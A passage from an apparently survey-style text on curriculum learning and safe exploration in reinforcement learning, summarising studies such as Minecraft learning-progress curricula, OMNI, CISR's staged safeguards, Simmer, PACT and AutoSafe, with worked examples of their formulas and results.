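In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) tried learning progress on a much longer list of tasks. Their agent played Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make tools that let them reach further materials. For each task, the agent had five minutes to obtain a requested item, one of 107 ranging from dirt to a diamond axe, and earned an extrinsic reward of 1 if it succeeded.

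Order matters in such a game because most items depend on others. In the extreme case, where each task becomes learnable only after the one before it, an agent that samples evenly from 107 tasks spends less than 1% of its attempts on the task it could currently learn. Kanitscheider and colleagues also explain why a designer shouldn't simply choose tasks of medium difficulty. An agent can collect jungle wood only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens 20% of the time, its success rate stays at 20% even after it has mastered the task, so the task still looks difficult although the agent's learning progress has fallen to zero.

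The curriculum measured progress as the gap between a fast and a slow running average of success. It gave extra weight to tasks with low success, to favor learning a new task a little over perfecting an old one. It then devoted about 90% of practice to the fifth of tasks with the highest scores.

In most versions, the agent also received an exploration bonus for collecting items on the list, whether or not anyone had requested them. The bonus halved with each further copy of the same item in an episode. These agents were therefore partly curiosity-driven, but only toward items that people had listed. The "dynamic" form of the bonus no longer applied to an item once the agent could obtain it on request more than 10% of the time. The table shows how many items each version learned to obtain in more than 5% of attempts.

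| How the next task was chosen | Exploration bonus | Items learned, of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly at random | None | 17 |
| Evenly at random | Fixed | 43 |
| Evenly at random | Dynamic | about 70 |
| By learning progress, counting only improvement | Dynamic | 79 |
| By learning progress, counting improvement and decline | Dynamic | 82 |

Most of the gain came from the bonus, which took the agent from 17 items to about 70. The curriculum added about 12 more. No version used the curriculum without the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show what ordering tasks would have achieved alone. The step from 43 to 70 is the most interesting for directing a curious agent. With the fixed bonus, an agent asked for something difficult could earn more reward by gathering familiar items it hadn't yet picked up in that episode. Taking those items off the bonus list removed the distraction and let the designers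 make the bonus ten times larger.

Counting decline as well as improvement made learning more stable. When only improvement counted, an agent that got better at collecting saplings received more requests for saplings and so spent more time above ground. It then got better at other surface tasks, received more requests for those, and forgot how to mine. It relearned its underground skills quickly once the curriculum returned to them, but the cycle kept repeating.

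Kanitscheider and colleagues ran each version only once, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, although they say that results varied little between runs. They published the study as "partial work", without comparisons to other methods. The study also provides no evidence about safety. An agent that drowned, fell off a cliff or walked into lava started again in a new world, and the count of items doesn't depend on how often that happened.

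### A teacher that sets the goals

Methods based on learning progress choose tasks from a list, but a second program can invent the goals. In *Learning with AMIGO* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020), a "teacher" network picks a square in a small grid world, and a "student" network has to change what is on that square, for example by moving there, taking a key or opening a door. The student receives a reward for reaching the goal and an extrinsic reward for solving the actual task. The teacher gains 0.7 if the student needs at least a threshold number of steps to reach the goal, and loses 0.3 if the student gets there sooner or not at all. Whenever the student passes this threshold ten times in a row, it rises by one step. The teacher is therefore rewarded only for goals that are difficult but possible, and the goals get harder as the student improves.

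On three tasks of medium difficulty, the student did about as well as agents using the best of the older curiosity bonuses. On the two hardest tasks, it earned average rewards of 0.44 and 0.17, while the six other methods earned nothing. The spread across five runs was at least as large as these averages, so training evidently succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

The grids contained walls, doors, keys, balls and chests, but nothing that could hurt the student. In a world with hazards, a goal beyond a row of traps could easily qualify as difficult but possible, and the teacher would have no reason to avoid it. (Adversarial environment design extends the idea by letting the teacher build whole environments.)

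### Asking a language model what is interesting

Learning progress has another problem in open-ended environments. An agent that has learned to collect two pieces of wood can make progress on collecting three, then four, and so on without learning anything a person would call new. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2024) therefore used a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting. Its prompt included examples of such choices and how well the agent could already do each task. They multiplied the sampling weights of tasks the model classified as boring by 0.001 and left the other tasks' weights, which were based on learning progress, unchanged.

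The agents in OMNI learned from a reward for completing their assigned tasks, without the exploration bonus that Kanitscheider and colleagues had used. OMNI is therefore evidence about choosing tasks for agents trained on task rewards, but it doesn't show how an agent with a novelty bonus would respond to such choices.

The first experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues took 15 tasks they considered interesting and added 90 boring ones, which repeated an interesting task several times, such as collecting several pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The second experiment used BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent follows written instructions, such as going to a red ball and then opening a door. There were 1,364 combinations of instructions.

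The third took place in a simulated kitchen, where the list of tasks was open-ended. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, proposed new tasks based on what the agent could and couldn't yet do, and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed each one. If the task was to pick up an apple and put it down, the code checked that the agent held the apple and later no longer held it.

| Environment | Success rate that counted as learned | Even sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
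|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 20% | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 20% | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulated kitchen | 60% | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The numbers are medians over ten runs. In Crafter, the agent also learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks with OMNI, compared with 9 with learning progress and 3 with even sampling. With OMNI, it learned more of the boring tasks too, even though it rarely practised them.

These results show that the choice of tasks can strongly affect what an agent learns, but they are weaker evidence about how well a language model can judge what is interesting. In Crafter, the researchers had decided beforehand that numerical repeats were boring, and the model mostly had to recognise them, which it did almost as well as a program that used the researchers' own labels. In BabyAI, average success over all the tasks stayed below 1% with every method. In the kitchen, the version that used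 only learning progress had to choose from randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard, so OMNI's advantage there may come as much from proposing feasible tasks as from proposing interesting ones. Each method was also tested only on tasks it had sampled itself.

The same mechanism could in principle discourage dangerous goals. If a language model flagged the stairs in the earlier example and the designer multiplied their progress by 0.001, their share of practice would fall from 59% to about 0.14%, or one attempt in 700. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. They removed the enemies and the need to find food from Crafter so that the agent could concentrate on gathering and crafting. A language model may also miss a danger if it has only a short description of the task. "Roll the ball to the far wall" sounds harmless if you don't know there are stairs on the way. The weight would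 also affect only which goals the agent chooses, so the agent could still wander onto the stairs during another task.

### Skills that people prefer

Some curious agents have no list of tasks. In skill discovery, the agent receives a reward for acquiring behaviours that differ from one another, in the hope that some will be useful later. This reward does not distinguish useful behaviours from harmful ones. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang and Moerland (2025) describe a simulated cheetah that learned to roll in every direction because this made its skills more diverse, when people would have preferred it to run.

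Their remedy uses a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data such as text and images. They extract from it a function that scores how well each state fits human intentions, then use the scores to re-weight the agent's reward for diversity. Agents trained this way learned not to flip or roll over and to keep out of hazardous areas. The method worked whether the agents received numerical readings of their state or images. Unlike the Minecraft and OMNI studies, this one tested whether curious agents with no extrinsic task reward would avoid hazards, so it bears more directly on safety.

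Re-weighting is still weaker than forbidding. Suppose the robot at the ledge receives a bonus of 1/√n on its n-th visit to a place, and a model gives the ledge a score of 0.05 and the corridor a score of 1. If the designer multiplies each bonus by its score, the first visit to the ledge is worth 0.05 instead of 1. The hundredth visit to the corridor is worth 0.1, so the robot now stays there. But after 400 visits, another visit to the corridor is worth less than 0.05, and the robot steps onto the ledge. In this example, a low score only delays the danger, and removing the attraction requires a score of exactly zero. Skill-discovery rewards aren't based on visit counts, so the delay would take a different form, but a large enough reward can always outweigh a small positive weight.

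People can also supply the judgement themselves through preference-based reinforcement learning. They compare recordings of an agent's behaviour, and a program uses their choices to infer a reward for training the agent. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) combines this approach with the reward for diverse skills and applies the preferences to each skill from start to finish. An earlier method extracted preferred skills from a fixed set of recordings. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) also uses human feedback in skill discovery.

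Preferences are a limited safeguard because human comparisons are expensive and people can compare only behaviour they have seen. An agent that learns from its own trials may have to fall down the stairs before anyone can mark the fall as undesirable. A foundation model can score the top of the stairs before the agent falls, but only if it recognises them as stairs.

### Giving a robot a purpose

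Roboticists face a related problem when they want a robot to keep learning in someone's home. If it explores freely, it may learn much that its owner has no use for, but if it only follows orders, it won't be ready for anything new. Baldassarre (2025), in *Open-Ended Learning Robots*, calls this the autonomy–alignment problem. He proposes that designers give the robot a purpose, which states what people want it to learn, do or avoid, regardless of the setting. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) had earlier set out a framework for such purposes, and several groups have since tried to build robots around the idea.

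*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model to pick out the objects relevant to a stated purpose, and the robot then concentrates its exploration on them. The tests took place in simulation.

In *Purpose-driven Open-Ended Learning*, Morelli, Romero and colleagues (2025) changed how a robot picks its goals. Their agent explores out of intrinsic motivation but sometimes receives a reward from the user. It then favours goals that share features with states that earned such rewards, and goals similar to those that met the user's request before, even if the new goals haven't yet earned anything. In a two-dimensional grid world and on a real robot, the agent collected more of the rewards that mattered to the user than one driven by intrinsic motivation alone, especially where there were many distracting goals. It could still make discoveries of its own.

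Similarity is a reasonable guide to what a user wants, but a poor guide to what is safe. Fetching a cup from the edge of a table is nearly the same task as fetching one from the middle. A robot rewarded for fetching cups from the middle would also tend to try fetching them from the edge, unless the features it uses to compare goals include the distance to the edge.

#### From a sentence to a drive

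In *From Language to Drives*, Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026) start with a user's request to a robot. A language model first discusses the request with the user until the user confirms that the model has understood it. A second stage breaks the agreed purpose into "missions", which are end states the robot should reach, each weighted by importance. A third stage writes a drive for each mission, which is a formula that equals zero when the mission is complete and grows the further the robot is from completing it. The robot acts to reduce its drives and learns for itself which actions do so.

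For a request to sort apples by colour, with the red one on the right of the table and the green one on the left, the system produced these drives for placing them:

red apple: max(0, 0.5 − x_red)
green apple: max(0, x_green − 0.5)

Here x is an apple's position from left to right, and 0.5 is the middle of the table. When the red apple is at 0.3, its drive is 0.2, and the robot can reduce the drive to zero by moving the apple past the middle. Two other drives concern grasping the apples.

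People can read and check such formulas and see what they leave out, which is hard to do with a neural network's learned preferences. If the robot knocked the green apple off the left edge of the table, the apple's position would still be below 0.5, so the placement drive would be zero. The request didn't mention dropping apples, and neither formula penalises it.

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested the conversation with 45 vague requests, 15 for each of three purposes, and compared the resulting descriptions with ideal ones they had written by hand. Pictures of the intended result helped when the system interpreted a request alone, but only dialogue with the user brought the descriptions consistently close to the ideal. The dialogue took 3 rounds on average with a picture and 4.5 without one.

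An expert then checked the drives. They were mostly valid for sorting apples and cylinders, but for stacking cylinders by size, 6 of the 15 sets were faulty, usually because the conversation had left something ambiguous. This is a problem because the system is meant for people without technical knowledge, who couldn't be expected to find the faulty formulas themselves. The researchers suggest a partial solution. Repeated runs produce nearly the same drives when a purpose is clear but varying drives when it is ambiguous, so the system could ask the user more questions when the drives vary.

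In the final test, the robot had to put a red cylinder in a box, and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials each, it usually finished in three or four steps, close to the minimum. The researchers used both a simulated and a physical robot and report the ten runs together. The test shows that a spoken purpose can direct a robot with its own motivations through a short, harmless task. It doesn't cover purposes of the kind "avoid this", which Baldassarre's definition also includes.

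### Accepting that some misalignment will remain

Some researchers doubt that any statement of human purposes could be complete enough to make a robot's learning safe. van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, argue that full alignment with human values is impossible. Whoever chooses the values won't represent everyone. A short list of values leaves much to interpretation, while a long list will contain conflicts. Values also change over time, and engineers may be unable to express every exception to them in a form a robot can use. Open-ended learning adds to the difficulty because a robot's designers can't know in advance what it will learn.

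They think getting as close to full alignment as possible is not enough, because a robot can match human values very closely and still learn one thing that nobody would accept. They therefore ask when the risk that remains after all precautions is acceptable, and compare the problem to designing a playground. Children will fall whatever the designer does, but the designer can make sure that they don't fall far or onto concrete.

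Van Lier and colleagues propose three conditions for accepting the remaining risk. The risk must be limited, which depends on how likely and severe the harm is and whether people can repair it. It must be justified to those who bear it, since even a small risk may be unfair if it falls entirely on workers or vulnerable users. And people must be able to revise the judgement later. The European Union's AI Act already requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable, but they point out that the Act doesn't fully settle how to decide what counts as acceptable.

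The condition on limits is stricter than the budget in a constrained Markov decision process, because that budget restricts only the average cost and so can permit a rare disaster. Van Lier and colleagues hold that a low probability doesn't make catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, but that a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are contained and easy to repair.

Their practical proposal resembles a curriculum of places. Developers first test what the robot can and can't do, and match its appearance to its abilities so that people know what to expect of it. Experts then decide where it may work and which safeguards it needs there. The robot next learns in an organisation such as a museum or a hospital, where several people supervise it, gradually widen its area of activity and phase out unwanted behaviour. This produces an "authorized envelope" of behaviours that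 the robot may learn. It moves into private homes only after this stage, and its learning there has to stay inside the envelope. If the robot proves unsuitable at any stage, people can stop the process or send the robot back for further development.

Nobody has tried this sequence with a robot, and the proposal contains no experiment. Van Lier and colleagues also leave open who would oversee the stages and what laws would enforce them. They defend the plan partly by analogy with animals. People have learned to live with animals by knowing roughly what each species can do and by requiring licences for the dangerous ones. But a dog's range of behaviour stays much the same from one generation to the next, while an open-ended robot is valuable because its range grows. The plan therefore needs a technical mechanism that keeps a robot's learning inside the envelope and that people can loosen as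 they gain evidence that the robot is ready for more.

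## Can safeguards be staged during training and then withdrawn?

Parents teaching a child to ride a bicycle start with training wheels, then run behind the child, then leave only elbow and knee guards, moving to each new stage once the child has managed the last. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, turned this idea into an algorithm called CISR, in which a "teacher" program chooses safeguards for a "student" agent and decides when to change them. As far as they knew, nobody had used a curriculum to keep an agent safe before. Their students learned from a task reward, without a curiosity bonus.

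### How the teacher works

People first give the teacher a fixed set of interventions. Each intervention i has a set of trigger states, Dᵢ, and a reset rule, Tᵢ, which moves the student from any trigger state to a safe one. For a robot learning near a flight of stairs, the trigger states could be positions within half a metre of the top step, and the reset could be a harness that lifts the robot back to the middle of the room. In a trigger state, the teacher overrides the student's action and the student gets a reward of 0 for that step. The environment otherwise works as usual.

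The student has to solve a constrained problem with two limits:

maximise over π: E[ Σ r ]  subject to  E[ visits to unsafe states ] ≤ κᵢ  and  E[ visits to trigger states ] ≤ τᵢ

Here κᵢ and τᵢ are the average numbers of real failures and rescues, respectively, that the teacher tolerates per episode. Without the limit on rescues, the student would lose little by running at the stairs and letting the harness catch it. The learning algorithm penalizes each rescue and keeps raising the penalty while the student exceeds the limit.

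The teacher improves its curriculum over a series of students. While a student trains, the teacher measures its average return and how far its rescues exceed the limit. The teacher switches to the next intervention once the return is above one threshold and the excess is below another. A curriculum with K switches therefore consists of K + 1 interventions and 2K thresholds, or 3K + 1 numbers. After each student finishes, an optimisation program uses its final score to propose new numbers for the next student.

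### Two guarantees

Turchetta and colleagues prove one proposition about safety after training, which they call eventual safety, and another about safety during training, which they call learning safety.

For eventual safety, let κ be the average number of failures per episode that the designer accepts once the student is on its own. If

τᵢ + κᵢ ≤ κ

then every policy that respects both limits under intervention i also respects κ without the teacher. To see why, consider how a student can fail alone. It may pass through a trigger state, where the teacher would have rescued it, or it may reach an unsafe state by a route that avoids the trigger states. Up to the first trigger state, the environment is the same with or without the teacher, so the probability of getting there is also the same, and it is at most τᵢ. Even if all of these visits now ended in failure, they would add at most τᵢ. The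 failures that avoid the trigger states already happened under supervision, and they add at most κᵢ. A student that needs rescue 0.02 times per episode and fails 0.01 times will therefore fail at most 0.03 times per episode alone.

Learning safety requires the trigger states to surround the danger. Let D be the set of unsafe states. Every unsafe state must also be a trigger state, and no action may lead directly from outside the trigger states to an unsafe state:

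D ⊆ Dᵢ  and  P(s′ | s, a) = 0 for every s outside Dᵢ, every s′ in D and every action a

The student can then reach a dangerous state only by first entering a trigger state, where the reset moves it away, so it never fails during training, whatever policy it tries. The belt of trigger states has to be deeper than the student's longest step. If a robot can travel half a metre between position checks, a 30-centimetre belt is too thin.

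Neither proposition guarantees that the student will learn anything. Eventual safety applies only to policies that meet both limits, and Turchetta and colleagues assume that training lasts long enough for the student to find such a policy. The policy must also stay fixed, so the guarantee no longer holds if the student keeps learning after the teacher is gone.

### Frozen Lake

The first experiment used a 10-by-10 map on which the student had to reach a goal without stepping into a lake. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped to either side with probability 0.1 per side. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 6, every other step carried a penalty of 0.01, and entering a lake ended the episode. The student saw the map but not the trigger states.

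The teacher had three interventions. Two were soft resets, which put the student back where it had been one step earlier. One triggered when the student was next to a lake, the other when it was two squares away. The third was a hard reset, which triggered next to a lake and sent the student back to the start. Turchetta and colleagues tuned the teacher on 30 students, the first ten with random curricula, then trained ten new students with the resulting curriculum. They repeated the procedure with three random seeds.

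| Safeguard during training | Success afterwards, alone | Failures during training, per student |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised curriculum | 96.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset next to a lake | 85.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset two squares away | 82.7% | 0 |
| Hard reset | 0% | 0 |
| Older teaching rule that starts afresh with each student | 57.4% | 0 |
| None | 76.8% | about 3,076 |

With the hard reset alone, students never learned to reach the goal. Squares next to lakes now ended a student's progress, just as the lakes did, so untrained students kept returning to the start and didn't explore far enough to find the reward. Curiosity bonuses are meant to solve this problem of rare rewards, but the experiment did not include a student with one.

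With a soft reset alone, students found the goal but stopped improving too early, because a slip towards a lake set them back only one step, while the same slip without the teacher ends the episode. The optimised curriculum began with a soft reset, which let students discover the goal, and then switched to the hard reset, which gave careless moves more serious consequences.

The optimised curriculum also produced better students than unprotected training did, so in this case safety during training did not reduce skill. Unprotected students learned sensible policies, but slowly.

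The zeros in the table exclude the tests that Turchetta and colleagues had to run on each finished student to tune the teacher. Their theory reserves an intervention to keep these tests safe, but in the experiments they scored the students in the original environment with no protection. Some of the 30 students had trained under bad curricula, so tuning a teacher this way could cause accidents with physical robots.

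### Lunar Lander

In the second, harder experiment, a student had to land a simulated spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rugged ground whose shape changed every episode. The student observed its own coordinates but not its distance from the ground, so only the pad was safe to land on.

Both interventions used an invisible funnel above the pad. If the craft drifted below the funnel's side, the teacher moved it back up and stopped its motion. Over the pad, the teacher intervened when the craft tilted or descended dangerously. The "narrow" funnel had very steep sides, so a craft at x = 0.25, just beyond the pad's edge at x = 0.2, triggered a rescue if it fell below a height of 1. With the "wide" funnel, a craft at the same x position could sink to 0.025 before triggering a rescue.

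| Safeguard during training | Success afterwards | Failure afterwards | Failures during training, per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised curriculum | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| Narrow funnel only | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide funnel only | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| None | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |

The narrow funnel guided students to the pad quickly, but they saw so little of the surrounding space that they soon stopped improving. The wide funnel was closer to the real conditions and made learning slow. The optimised curriculum started with the narrow funnel and switched to the wide one. Some training failures remained because learning safety requires interventions that completely surround the danger, and these don't.

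After training, students from the curriculum failed slightly more often than unprotected students, at 10.5% against 7.9%. The curriculum prevented about 1,227 failures per student during training but added 2.6 failures per hundred landings afterwards. If all failures are equally bad, the extra ones cancel the benefit after about 47,000 landings. One spacecraft will never land that often, but a thousand craft running copies of the same policy would reach that total after 47 landings each. The curriculum can therefore cause more failures than it prevents when a company trains a policy once and copies it widely.

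The difference in final success rates is uncertain, however. When Turchetta and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, students from the curriculum succeeded slightly more often than unprotected students, at 89.2% against 88.5%. But when the same curriculum was used on other kinds of students, the repeats showed slightly lower success rates than without protection, at 83.4% against 86.0% for students with noisy sensors and 92.1% against 94.5% for students with a smaller network. But during training, unprotected students failed more than 1,100 times each in every version, and students from the curriculum fewer than three times.

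Tuning a curriculum takes a lot of training, so it is useful that the curriculum also works on students it wasn't tuned for. Tuning the teacher for Lunar Lander meant trying 14 curricula on ten students each. Turchetta and colleagues suggest tuning the teacher in a simulator and then applying its curriculum to physical robots, though they tested only simulated students.

### What someone has to know beforehand

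The teacher in CISR doesn't have to know how to do the task, what reward the student receives, or how the whole environment works.

But someone has to define the trigger states. Turchetta and colleagues derived them from the positions of the lakes in Frozen Lake and the position of the pad in Lunar Lander, so they knew where the danger was before training began. Someone also has to build resets that work from every trigger state. Systems that prevent aircraft from stalling come close to doing this, but there is no general equivalent for a robot learning in a kitchen. In an open-ended environment, the trigger states would also become incomplete, because a robot that builds ramps creates ledges that none of them covers.

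Withdrawing a safeguard makes sense only if it can't be kept. Turchetta and colleagues assume that the interventions are unavailable after training. Their example is a laboratory's motion-capture equipment, which can track a robot and prevent collisions only there. If a safety controller is practical to deploy with the robot, they expect designers to build it in from the start.

How a curious student would behave under such a teacher is an open question. The proof of learning safety doesn't use the reward, so trigger states that surround the danger would hold back a curious student too. Eventual safety doesn't depend on the reward either, but it requires a student that rarely needs rescue, and curiosity could make rescues more frequent. In the ledge example, the count-based bonus for the middle of the room falls to 0.01 after 10,000 visits, while the bonus for the first step beyond the trigger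 states is still 1 when the teacher is removed. A robot that kept learning from curiosity would then have a strong incentive to go where the teacher used to stop it. Freezing the policy before removing the teacher avoids this problem, but it also ends the robot's learning.

### Starting with a small safety budget

A designer can change how much harm the constraint allows instead of changing the intervention. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) introduces Simmer, a method that starts training with a strict safety budget and gradually loosens it to the intended level. Here too, the agents learned from task rewards without a curiosity bonus.

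The method adds one number to what the agent observes, the budget it has left. Ignoring discounting, this number starts at the full budget d and falls by the cost c of each step:

z₀ = d,  zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ

Suppose a robot has two acceptable routes to a goal. One touches a hazard early, the other touches it late, and the routes cross in the middle. A robot that has taken the early risk would exceed its risk budget if it also took the late one. At the crossing, it can tell which route it took from its remaining budget, but not from its position alone. In a simple pendulum swing-up task, adding the remaining budget to the agent's input almost eliminated violations of the average-cost limit and made it unnecessary to change the budget during training.

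Safeguards start strict because untrained agents cause a burst of harm at the beginning, and Sootla and colleagues observed smaller bursts with smaller budgets. They also built two programs that adjust the budget during training. One, borrowed from control engineering, lowers the budget when the measured harm exceeds the planned level and raises it when the harm stays below that level. The other learns by trial and error whether to raise, keep or lower the budget. In a stricter version of the pendulum task, where no single run was supposed to exceed the limit, both programs reduced the number of runs that did.

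The larger experiments used a fixed schedule in six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated worlds in which robots drive to goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. The budget rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Compared with the same algorithm at a constant budget of 25, the schedule lowered the rate of cost over training by 22% to 30%. Final returns were lower in four tasks, by up to 13%, and higher in two.

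Most of this reduction may reflect the smaller allowance. If the four stages are equally long, an agent that always uses its whole allowance averages 17.5, which is 30% less than 25. The agents with the schedule could therefore have produced the measured reduction without learning more safely. The result is still useful because they caused less harm during training and mostly ended up about as capable.

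Simmer has no rescues, so the agent learns which actions are dangerous by taking them. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter start reduces the initial burst of violations but doesn't eliminate it, and they see no way to do so without further assumptions about the environment. They suggest adding resets like those in CISR. They also note that the method requires extra training, since the agent in effect learns a series of policies, one for each budget.

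### Tightening constraints on a trained robot

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, move in the opposite direction, from no constraint to a full one. They start with a diffusion policy that has already learned its robot task by imitating demonstrations. A diffusion policy is a network that generates a movement by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step. The later safety training uses only costs, with no task reward or curiosity bonus. The robot incurs a cost for actions such as poking an object with the gripper or tilting a bottle that isn't above the cup.

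Their target policy keeps the robot's old habits but makes costly actions less likely. If μ(a | s) is the old probability of action a in state s, and c(s, a) is its cost, the new probability is proportional to

μ(a | s) · exp(−η·λ·c(s, a))

where λ sets the final strength of the constraint and η rises from 0 to 1 during training. Suppose the robot grasps a bottle in either of two ways, each half the time. One has a cost of 0 and the other a cost of 1, and λ is 2. At η = 0, the robot uses the costly grasp 50% of the time, at η = 0.5 about 27%, and at η = 1 about 12%.

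With unlimited data and a large enough network, the gradual schedule ends at the same policy as imposing the full constraint at once, so any benefit must come from the intermediate stages of training. Wu and colleagues explain that a sudden change pushes the robot into situations unlike those in its demonstrations, where it acts badly. It then trains on that bad behavior and gets worse, with no task reward at this stage to correct it. When they imposed the constraint at once, the robot's performance dropped sharply, whereas with a linear schedule it improved smoothly.

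They also prove that, if training solves the problem at each step exactly, the average weighted cost never rises from one step to the next. The distance between the new policy and the old one, measured by a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most

Δη · Δℓ

where Δη is the increase in η and Δℓ the difference between the highest and lowest possible weighted cost. With twenty equal steps, the limit on each change is a twentieth of what it would be with a single step. The guarantee covers the weighted sum of all the costs, so one kind of harm could increase if another fell by more.

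Wu and colleagues applied the method to four robot policies on seven simulated two-armed tasks. Depending on the policy, the average share of runs without a safety violation rose from 32–41% to 41–65%, and the success rate rose from 27–56% to 43–81%. Safety and success may have improved together because some unsafe actions, such as knocking over a bottle, also make the task fail. But even the safest policy violated a safety requirement in 35% of runs. On a physical robot that handled eggs, nails, a capped bottle and a graphics card, the rate of safe runs rose by an average of 36.0%.

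This method withdraws a safeguard after training, but that safeguard does not protect the robot. Computing the costs requires the exact positions of objects, which come from the simulator or from extra sensors. The finished robot works without this information because training has built its effect into the policy. During training, however, nothing stops the robot from causing harm. It collects data by running its current policy, which at the start is the old policy that was unsafe in most runs.

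Simmer and PACT work in opposite directions, which makes sense given where their agents start. A new agent has no skill to lose and does much of its damage early, so a strict beginning helps. But a sudden constraint can make a robot that already knows how to pour water forget the skill. Neither experiment shows which direction suits an agent that is skilled at some things and curious about others.

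### Withdrawing a safe controller on a schedule

The most direct test of withdrawing a safeguard had a poor result. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained agents alongside a safe controller that engineers designed from a model of the system. In simulation, the agents balanced a pole on a cart, regulated blood glucose, flew a quadrotor and steered a four-legged robot. They learned from task rewards, with an algorithm that also encouraged random variation in actions but gave no bonus for novelty.

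One of the methods in the comparison, AdaLam, blends the two sources of action:

executed action = (1 − λ)·(agent's action) + λ·(safe action)

The safe controller has full control at λ = 1, and the agent has full control at λ = 0. In an ablation (a test that varies one part of a method), Cao and colleagues started λ close to 1 and lowered it on a schedule. Training was safe at first. In the two simpler tasks, balancing the pole and regulating glucose, the agent could learn from the data that the safe controller produced. In more complex tasks, the agent could not learn from that data. As λ fell, violations became frequent, and the agent learned too little from the resulting data to settle on a good policy.

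A small calculation suggests why. Suppose the safe controller steers right with a force of 0.5 while the agent has the bad habit of steering left with a force of 1. At λ = 0.9 the executed action is

0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35

which is to the right and safe. At λ = 0.3 it is −0.55, to the left. The agent's habit hasn't changed. It was dangerous from the beginning, and the controller concealed it.

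CISR guards against this by penalizing students for each rescue, which gives them a reason to stop needing rescues, and by having the teacher move on only once rescues are rare. The scheduled version of AdaLam lowered λ whether or not the agent was ready. This probably explains much of the difference, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same task. CISR's teacher also switched between safeguards during training and removed the last one only at the end.

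A safeguard can prevent the learning that would make it unnecessary. Cao and colleagues show this with a controller that takes over completely whenever the pole and cart approach the limit of safety. The controller always pulled the cart towards the centre, while the agent had to hold it at the centre, or 0.1 or 0.2 metres to one side, depending on the task. In both off-centre tasks, takeovers became less frequent for about 20,000 steps, then stopped declining. The agent's choices don't affect the outcome during a takeover, so it learns little about which choice would have avoided the takeover.

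Their own method, AutoSafe, reduces the controller's influence without ever removing it. The weight λ depends on the safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its edge:

λ = (exp(p·(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

The agent learns the value of p along with its policy. As p grows, the agent gains more control away from the edge. Halfway to the edge, at m = 0.5, the controller's weight is 0.38 when p is 1 but less than 0.01 when p is 10. At the edge, the controller's weight is 1 for every p, so it keeps control there.

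In the main experiment, AutoSafe had no violations in five runs of each of the four tasks. At its least cautious safety threshold, it averaged one violation per run with the quadrotor and one with the four-legged robot. Cao and colleagues also trained it on a physical cart and pole, where the controller's average weight fell as the agent improved.

Raising p on a fixed schedule worked about as well as learning p, except on the quadrotor, so a fixed schedule is not always harmful. AdaLam's schedule took control away from the safe controller everywhere, including at the edge of the safe region, whereas raising p takes it away only where the agent still has room for error. However, raising p requires the controller to stay on the machine permanently, so a laboratory harness can't serve as the safeguard.

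## Does ordering tasks from safe to dangerous reduce accidents?

AutoSafe needs a safe controller that stays on the machine permanently, which many designers don't have. They may still be able to choose the agent's tasks and start with ones where little can go wrong. An agent learning to drive, for example, could begin on empty roads and meet other cars and pedestrians only after it has learned to steer. Once an episode begins, this kind of curriculum neither rescues the agent, as the teacher in CISR did, nor overrides its actions.

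Researchers have tested ordering tasks from safe to dangerous on agents that learn from task rewards alone, so their results are only indirect evidence about agents with a curiosity bonus.

### When the next goal lies inside a hazard

An ordinary curriculum can make training more dangerous. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with safety-maze, a square map with coordinates from −9 to 9. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and loses 1 point of reward per step until it reaches a goal. Entering the hazardous area incurs a cost of 0.25. The safety budget D is zero, so the agent should never enter that area. A safe route runs along the bottom, up the right side and along the top, where the target tasks have their goals.

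A task in this maze consists of a goal's position and a tolerance, which is how close the agent has to get to the goal. Tasks get harder as the goal gets farther away and the tolerance gets narrower. The hazard and the walls are the same in every task.

The ordinary curriculum is CURROT, a program published in 2022 that moves tasks step by step towards the target. It picks the next distribution of tasks, p, by solving

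minimise over p: W(p, target)  subject to  V(x) ≥ ζ for every task x in p  and  W(p, p₊) ≤ ε

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the goals in one distribution must move to turn it into another. V(x) is the agent's expected reward on task x, ζ is the lowest acceptable reward, and p₊ consists of tasks the agent has recently succeeded at. The agent therefore practises the tasks closest to the target that it can already do, and new tasks never differ much from ones it has mastered. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes related curricula, including one where the distance between two tasks also depends on how well the agent performs on them. CURROT's distance does not account for what lies between the agent and the goal.

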